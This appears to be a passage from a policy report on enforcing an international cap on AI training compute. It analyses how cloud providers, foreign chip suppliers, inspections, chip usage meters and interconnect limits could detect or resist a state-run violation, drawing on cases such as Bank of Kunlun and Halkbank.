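However, doubt about immunity does change what companies do. A US official told The Washington Times (2026) that some providers began refusing Section 702 directives in 2024, as the law came close to expiring. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that wants stronger limits on surveillance, argues that companies have no incentive to stop cooperating, because the immunity continues after the law lapses and defiance can cost $250,000 a day or more. Both accounts can be true if the companies that hesitated in 2024 were unsure of their protection. This suggests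 that a provider will sometimes resist its own government if the legal risk is real, which is encouraging for gatekeeper liability. An AI agreement could require each state to pass a law barring officials from waiving the provider's duty, although a legislature could repeal that law.

Courts sometimes stop the state. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. That was very fast for a court, but the run in the example would have passed the cap on day 30. The steel companies could also sue openly. When Yahoo challenged a secret surveillance directive in 2008, it lost, and the public did not learn the company's name until 2013.

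Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a more current test, though it concerns a developer's models rather than rented compute. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company. Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the legality of such an order would depend on what the government demanded, and that the act's ambiguities helped both sides.

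The Pentagon instead used two separate legal powers to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and restrict the use of its models in military work. A judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, but an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one in September, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

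Anthropic refused and could say so publicly. The courts protected it from the consequences, but only partly and slowly. A cloud provider that depended on government contracts might decide that refusing was not worth such consequences, even if no law compelled it to serve the ministry.

### When the violator can repay the fine

A fine deters a provider only if the provider ends up losing the money. Suppose the host state wants to look compliant and fines the provider $400 million for hosting the ministry's run. It could then overpay the provider by $400 million on another contract, leaving neither with a net loss. A 1958 law already lets US agencies promise to cover contractors' losses from unusually hazardous work, so a promise of repayment would not seem strange to a defense supplier.

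The earlier condition for refusing a known violator needs three more terms to cover this case. The provider will refuse the ministry if

d × (min(F, A) − R + L) > m + s × G + C

As before, d × min(F, A) is the expected fine, and m + s × G is what the provider gains by serving the customer. R is the amount the state repays, and C is the cost of disobeying the state. L is whatever the provider would lose outside the host state's control, such as foreign contracts.

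In an invented example, the provider earns $12 million from the run, has no share in the gain and faces a 30% chance of detection. It would refuse an ordinary customer, because the expected fine of $120 million exceeds its $12 million profit. If the customer is the ministry, the state repays the whole fine. If the state also fines the provider $250,000 a day for 90 days for refusing, then refusing costs it $34.5 million ($12 million in lost profit plus $22.5 million in fines). The provider would then refuse only if it expected to lose more than $115 million abroad if the run were detected.

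Many large providers would lose far more than that. A company such as Alibaba or Microsoft, with billions of dollars of foreign business, might therefore try hard to avoid the ministry's project. This is the best objection to the claim that liability fails completely. But if secrecy cut the chance of detection to 3%, the losses abroad would have to exceed $1.15 billion to deter a provider. Executives who live in the host state may also fear prison more than the company's losses. And the ministry can choose a provider with no foreign business.

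### When the violator controls the reports

A provider's records normally reach other countries through its own regulator. If that regulator answers to the government behind the training run, it can withhold the provider's report, and the government can dictate what the provider sends to an international body.

Some states have opened their records under outside pressure. For more than a decade, China prevented American inspectors from fully examining the work of Chinese firms that audited companies listed in the United States. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. China agreed to let inspectors in in 2022, and they found serious faults in seven of the first eight audits they reviewed. But China had a commercial reason to give way, and the papers concerned private companies. It would be much less likely to show foreign inspectors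 the records of a secret military project.

A state that controls the provider will find its employees harder to control than its reports. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from state suppression. They think the effectiveness of whistleblower programs depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Suppose 500 people at the provider and the ministry know about the run, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of telling an outsider before it ends. The chance that at least one does is about 39%. If the ministry limits the secret to 30 people, that chance falls to 3%.

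Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, revealed that the company had given the National Security Agency access to its network in San Francisco. But the wiretapping program had operated for about four years before the New York Times exposed it, long enough for 16 consecutive 90-day training runs. Leaks may therefore be better at discouraging a long program than at stopping a single run. They are also less likely where the penalty for revealing state secrets is severe.

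### What a provider's silence is worth

Other parties to an AI agreement would have to decide how much to infer from a provider's silence. The numbers here are invented, but the method applies to any estimates.

Suppose the other parties think there is a 10% chance that a violation is occurring. If there is a violation, an independent provider would report it 60% of the time. If there is none, the provider would raise a false alarm 2% of the time.

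Out of 1,000 such situations, 100 would involve a violation, and an independent provider would stay silent in 40 of those and in 882 of the 900 innocent ones. So 40 of the 922 silent cases would involve a violation. Silence would therefore lower the probability of a violation from 10% to about 4%, while a report would raise it to 77%, since 60 of the 78 reports would be correct.

A provider under orders to stay silent would do so in all 1,000 situations, so its silence would leave the chance of a violation at the original 10%. Asking three compelled providers would add nothing, because all three would stay silent. Three independent providers, perhaps the cloud provider, its landlord and the company that maintains the servers, would miss only about 6% of violations (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), provided that each could see the run and their mistakes were unrelated. They would also raise more false alarms,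 in about 6% of situations without a violation.

| Who is silent | Chance of silence if there is a violation | Chance of silence if there is none | Chance of a violation, given the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One independent provider | 40% | 98% | 4.3% |
| Three independent providers | 6.4% | 94% | 0.7% |
| One compelled provider | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Three compelled providers | 100% | 100% | 10% |
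| Three providers, with a 50% chance that the host state has silenced them all | 53% | 97% | 5.7% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because outsiders would seldom know whether a secret order existed. The other parties learn less from the silence of three providers that may be under such an order than from the silence of one provider they can trust. Parties to an AI agreement should therefore be careful about counting reports from several companies in the same country as separate confirmations. They would gain more from one source that the host state cannot silence.

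Employees could expose a secret run even if the state had silenced every provider. If 500 people knew about the run and there was a 39% chance that one of them would leak it, the absence of a leak would lower the estimated probability of a secret run from 10% to about 6%. If only 30 people knew, the probability would stay close to 10%.

### The Bank of Kunlun

The Bank of Kunlun began as a small city bank in Karamay, an oil town in China's Xinjiang region. The state oil company CNPC took control of it in 2009, and it became the main channel for China's payments for Iranian oil. In July 2012 the US Treasury cut it off from American banks for moving hundreds of millions of dollars for sanctioned Iranian banks. This would have been disastrous for a large international bank, but Kunlun had little business abroad to lose and went on handling Iranian payments for years.

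China's largest banks are also state-owned, but they behaved more cautiously. In May 2013 the Bank of China closed the account of North Korea's main foreign-exchange bank, two months after the United States sanctioned it. The Chinese government was angry about a recent North Korean nuclear test, so the closure may have been partly its policy. Even so, the contrast suggests that a bank's foreign business affects its behavior more than its ownership does. It also shows how a state can keep its big banks out of sanctioned trade while sending that trade through a small one.

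Outside pressure still had some effect on Kunlun. In late 2018, as the United States restored its oil sanctions on Iran, the bank reportedly told customers that it would stop accepting Iranian payments. When it resumed, it handled only trade that the sanctions allowed. CNPC had far more business abroad than Kunlun did, which may explain the change.

The ministry could set up the same kind of provider for compute. The 9,600 accelerators would cost about $288 million, a small sum for a government that expected a strategic advantage. The provider would need no foreign customers, shareholders or bank loans, so L would be close to zero, and the state would cover everything else.

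An AI agreement could make this harder by requiring large clusters to belong to companies with substantial assets in other member states, or by placing foreign staff at the largest sites. Governments might accept such terms for commercial data centers but would probably refuse them for military ones. A captive provider is also more vulnerable than Kunlun was, because a bank can move money with little more than accounts and staff, while a training run needs thousands of accelerators, which most states cannot make.

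## Suppliers beyond the violating state's reach

A ministry that sets up its own cloud provider still needs accelerators, and almost every accelerator depends on companies in several countries. The ministry can't order foreign companies to serve it or to keep silent, so they may still work as gatekeepers when domestic companies don't. The evidence for this comes from US export controls, trade data and one sanctions case.

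### If China breaks the agreement

Foreign companies could supply almost every stage of China's chip production, but US controls already stop many of the sales that states might threaten to stop under an AI agreement. Nvidia supplied about a third of China's accelerators in the first half of 2026, by IDC's count. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said of China that "we have now dropped to zero". If that is true, Nvidia has few Chinese sales left to withhold.

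Huawei is filling part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 accelerators will have the combined computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship this year. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor. Only about 240,000 of the accelerators will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory that is probably Chinese, and the remaining 510,000 will use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled.

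Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026 and calls its smuggling estimate speculative. South Korean memory makers could limit future smuggling by checking their distributors more strictly, but they cannot take back what Huawei already has.

SMIC, China's leading foundry, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits. Epoch AI expects this restriction to keep SMIC at roughly the 5-nanometer generation until at least the end of the decade. China can still buy many other machines. Besi, a Dutch company that makes equipment for bonding chips together, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter. Huawei plans to use this kind of bonding from 2030 to stack the processors in its accelerators. A Dutch refusal to sell the equipment could therefore hinder Huawei's production of later chips, but it would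 not affect a training run this year.

Overseas data centers could act much faster. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s (likely range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). Chinese companies use a large part of that remotely, through the cloud. A provider in Malaysia could close an account in the middle of a run if the Malaysian government let it.

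A ministry that wanted secrecy would probably use chips in its own country instead. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a working data center in Inner Mongolia that runs entirely on Huawei chips and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, the data center could finish the illegal run in the example in about 11 days, and no foreign supplier could switch it off.

Huawei's software may make such a run harder than this suggests. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The delivery company Meituan, however, says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Even at 20% utilization, the Horinger site would need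 only three weeks for the example run.

### If the United States breaks the agreement

Most of the chip designers and the five largest owners of compute are American, so the US government could order them to cooperate. The suppliers outside US territory are mainly in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan.

Taiwan is the most important supplier. As of January 2026, it supplied 94% of American imports of graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, according to the economics firm Chmura. That figure excludes chips made in the United States, where TSMC has a factory in Arizona. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* notes that Taiwan also packages and tests chips. The US government could seize the Arizona factory, but it would still need materials, parts and probably engineers from abroad.

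Two of the three main HBM makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Epoch AI's model assumes that Nvidia will use 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. Micron, the American supplier, could not replace both of its rivals quickly.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan's Tokyo Electron dominates the market for the equipment that coats wafers for them. If they stopped serving factories in the United States, production there would suffer as machines broke down. But American developers get most of their chips from Taiwan, so the two companies would have to refuse TSMC as well to have much effect.

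China would have some leverage of its own. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) reports that China makes roughly half of the world's printed circuit boards, the boards that hold chips and other components. It warns that losing this supply would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors. Such a cutoff would harm many companies that had nothing to do with AI.

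The allied suppliers would probably keep supplying the United States even if it violated an agreement. Taiwan relies on American weapons, and South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands rely on American military protection. Their chipmakers also need American machines and design software. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. An AI agreement could require its parties to suspend shipments automatically after an international body confirmed a violation, so that no government had to confront Washington alone. Some governments would probably refuse to sign such a clause.

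| Foreign supplier | If China is the violator | If the United States is the violator | When a refusal takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Nvidia and AMD, already restricted | None of comparable size outside China | At the next delivery |
| Foundries | TSMC, already restricted | TSMC, the dominant source | After several months |
| Memory makers | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, already restricted | SK Hynix and Samsung | After several months |
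| Equipment makers | Dutch, Japanese and American companies | Dutch and Japanese companies | Months for servicing, years for new machines |
| Overseas data centers | A substantial source of rented compute | A minor source | Within minutes |

### What a country can do with the chips it has

Most of these refusals would stop only new supply. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. If those shares applied to the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the United States would have about 14 million and China about 2 million. The 9,600 chips in the example would be 0.07% of the American stock or 0.5% of the Chinese stock.

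Estimates of how long AI chips last vary widely. In *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025), the data scientist David Bader says that about 9% of AI processors fail each year and that a chip is useful for training for 18 to 24 months. The same article also gives an estimate that chips physically wear out after five to 10 years. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their realistic useful life at one to three years.

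The shorter estimates mostly measure how long a chip can compete with newer ones. A state that cannot buy newer chips has no reason to retire working ones, so the physical lifetime is the better guide. If 9% of its chips failed every year and nobody repaired them, half would still work after about seven years. Better software could also make them faster. Fortune cites analysts who say it can make Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first.

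The table estimates what would happen if every foreign supplier stopped on the same day. It assumes that 9% of chips fail each year without repair and that the country's stock would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, the growth rate Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives for quarterly sales worldwide. It also assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the slower of the two rates discussed earlier.

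| Years after the cutoff | Chips still working | Compute as a share of what the country would have bought by then | Value for training, compared with the day of the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 36% | 2.7 times |
| 2 | 83% | 13% | 7.5 times |
| 3 | 75% | 5% | 20 times |

A cutoff would therefore put the violator far behind countries that could still buy chips. That is a serious penalty if the violator broke the agreement to gain an advantage over those countries. A cutoff does much less to prevent a dangerous model, because the violator's old chips could train more capable models every year. The figures in the last column may be too high for an isolated country, since its researchers would also need compute to discover better algorithms, but they could copy many published methods.

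### Spare parts and software support

Stopping maintenance would have little effect on a single run. At Bader's failure rate, a cluster of 9,600 chips would lose about 220 in 90 days, so the ministry could keep a few hundred spares. It would need to start with about 15,400 chips to have 9,600 working after five years without repairs. Servers also need fans, power supplies and network parts, but many companies make these, and a state could strip them from other machines.

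Smuggled chips help test whether buyers can manage without the vendor's support, because Nvidia says it supports only authorized products. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's compute. Buyers evidently expect to use these chips without much official help. In July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing restricted Nvidia chips, and that one repaired up to 500 a month. At a 9% annual failure rate, that company alone could keep up with the failures in a fleet of about 67,000 chips.

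Software already on a server keeps working even if the seller withdraws its support. A Chinese operator would lose help from Nvidia's engineers, security fixes and improvements for new kinds of model. This loss would matter more over several years than over 90 days. An American operator would lose almost nothing if foreign suppliers withdrew support, because the main software companies are American.

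Chip factories are more vulnerable than data centers. Their machines need regular servicing, specialized parts and frequent adjustment, often by the manufacturer's own staff. If manufacturers refused to service the machines, a violator's chip output could fall within months, but its existing clusters would keep running.

### Would strict refusal speed up China's own chips?

Critics of export controls argue that refusing to sell chips to China creates a protected market for Huawei. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says that the controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production and that scarcity probably encouraged many of China's innovations in AI models. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) adds that rivals, including Chinese ones, could gain the revenue American chipmakers lose.

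Huawei is moving quickly. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company brought forward the training version of its next accelerator, the Ascend 960, by three quarters of a year, while admitting that it could not meet demand. But China was already subsidizing its chip industry before the 2022 export controls, so a correlation between the controls and the industry's growth does not show how much of that growth the controls caused.

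The usual reply is that Huawei remains far behind. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that a country needs both good chips and very large numbers of them. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. It expects Huawei's individual chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. The controls on memory and lithography machines are a large part of the reason. Huawei gains customers when other vendors refuse to sell chips, but these controls limit how many it can serve.

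This is a good reply if the aim is to keep China behind the United States, but it is weaker if the aim is to enforce a fixed cap on training, because China could break the cap without Huawei catching up with Nvidia. In 2028, 1% of Nvidia's output would be about a million H100-equivalents, enough for roughly 100 clusters of 9,600. Even the 240,000 accelerators that use Chinese HBM in 2026 match about 120,000 H100s, enough for a dozen such clusters.

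An AI agreement could weaken the incentive to replace foreign suppliers by promising continued supply to countries that obey it. China gains little from restraint if suppliers refuse to sell to it anyway. It would still want some domestic production as insurance, and it would stockpile if it expected a cutoff. Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, before American controls on it took effect. The parties would therefore do better to agree in advance on the response to a violation and apply it without a long notice period.

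### Halkbank and pressure from abroad

Foreign governments can also threaten a state-controlled provider directly, by prosecuting it or closing their markets to it. In 2019 US prosecutors charged Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, with helping Iran evade sanctions. They accused it of secretly transferring $20 billion of restricted funds, partly by converting oil revenue into gold and documenting food shipments that never happened (Cohen and Ward, 2026, *US Department of Justice formally moves to drop Halkbank case*).

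Halkbank pleaded not guilty and argued that a state-owned company should be immune from prosecution in a foreign court. American courts let the case go ahead, and in October 2025 the Supreme Court left that decision in place. The Turkish government's relations with Washington soon protected the bank, however. President Erdogan said that President Trump had told him in September that "the Halkbank problem is finished for us."

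Halkbank and US prosecutors made a deal that took effect on March 11, 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Halkbank says case in US to end fully after court approval*. Halkbank paid nothing and admitted no crime. It agreed to avoid transactions that benefit Iran and to let an outside expert review its compliance. On June 10, after the review found no violations, prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the case. The bank announced on June 17 that the court had agreed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US court dismisses case against Türkiye's Halkbank*.

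The prosecution did get Halkbank to change its procedures, and the Justice Department said the outcome served its aim of curbing support for Iran. But the case took more than six years and ended without a fine. A provider that expects its government to negotiate an end to such a case will discount the threat. In the earlier example, the provider would refuse the ministry only if it expected to lose more than $115 million abroad. If it saw a 75% chance of a deal that canceled the loss, it would refuse only if the threatened loss were more than $460 million.

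Governments can close their markets to a supplier without a trial. Microsoft earns about half of its revenue outside the United States, so foreign governments could threaten it with losing far more than $460 million. But many of them run their own services on Microsoft's software, which makes the threat harder to carry out. Huawei has less to lose because sanctions already exclude it from many markets. That may change if it succeeds in selling AI chips abroad. It is exploring sales in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

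### Checks that do not rely on the operator

Some evidence is available without the violator's help. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's size partly from satellite images and a model of its cooling equipment. It also found that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such methods can reveal that a country has more compute than it admits, but not what the chips are computing.

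Inspectors could learn more by counting chips and installing cameras. Foreign technicians living near the site could watch it continuously and would be harder to deceive than visitors. The host state would still have to give them visas, let them move around the building and not interfere with their communications.

Chips could also have built-in usage limits. Ansari describes a design in which small security blocks count down a usage allowance and stop the chip until it receives a new license. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. With an allowance of 10^21 operations per chip, the cluster of 9,600 would stop after about 29 days, just short of the 10^25 cap. Permitted work, such as running a chatbot, would also use up the allowance, so somebody would have to check how the chips had been used before issuing a new license.

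Nobody has built a working prototype of such a meter, and chips already installed would not have one. If Nvidia alone issued the licenses, the US government could order it to renew them. A safer design would require signatures from organizations in several countries, and TSMC would have to confirm that every chip it made had the meter.

Limiting the connections between chips may be possible sooner. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. A group serving a chatbot that sends out 100,000 words or word fragments a second, at four bytes each, would need less than one megabyte per second. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte update for a large model would take more than 11 days to send, so the groups could hardly train together. A developer that compressed its updates a hundredfold could cut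 that to about three hours, so the limit would need to be tested against compression.

| Check | What it needs from the host state | How the host state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and foreign customs data | Nothing | Spread chips among ordinary buildings or smuggle them |
| Location signals | Chips with secure keys and a network connection | Extract a key or disconnect the chips |
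| Inspectors and cameras | Entry to every large site | Hide chips elsewhere or refuse entry |
| Resident foreign staff | Visas, safety and free communication | Threaten or expel them |
| Usage allowances on chips | Installation of the new chips | Tamper with them or use older and domestic chips |
| Limits on connections | Access to install and inspect the equipment | Add hidden links |

None of these checks could force a determined government to stop, but several would make defiance visible. The other parties would notice if a government expelled inspectors or disconnected thousands of chips, while a compelled provider could stay silent and appear innocent. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first bomb in October 2006, so other governments had almost four years to respond. If China expelled inspectors from a site like Horinger, it could finish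 the example run in 11 days.
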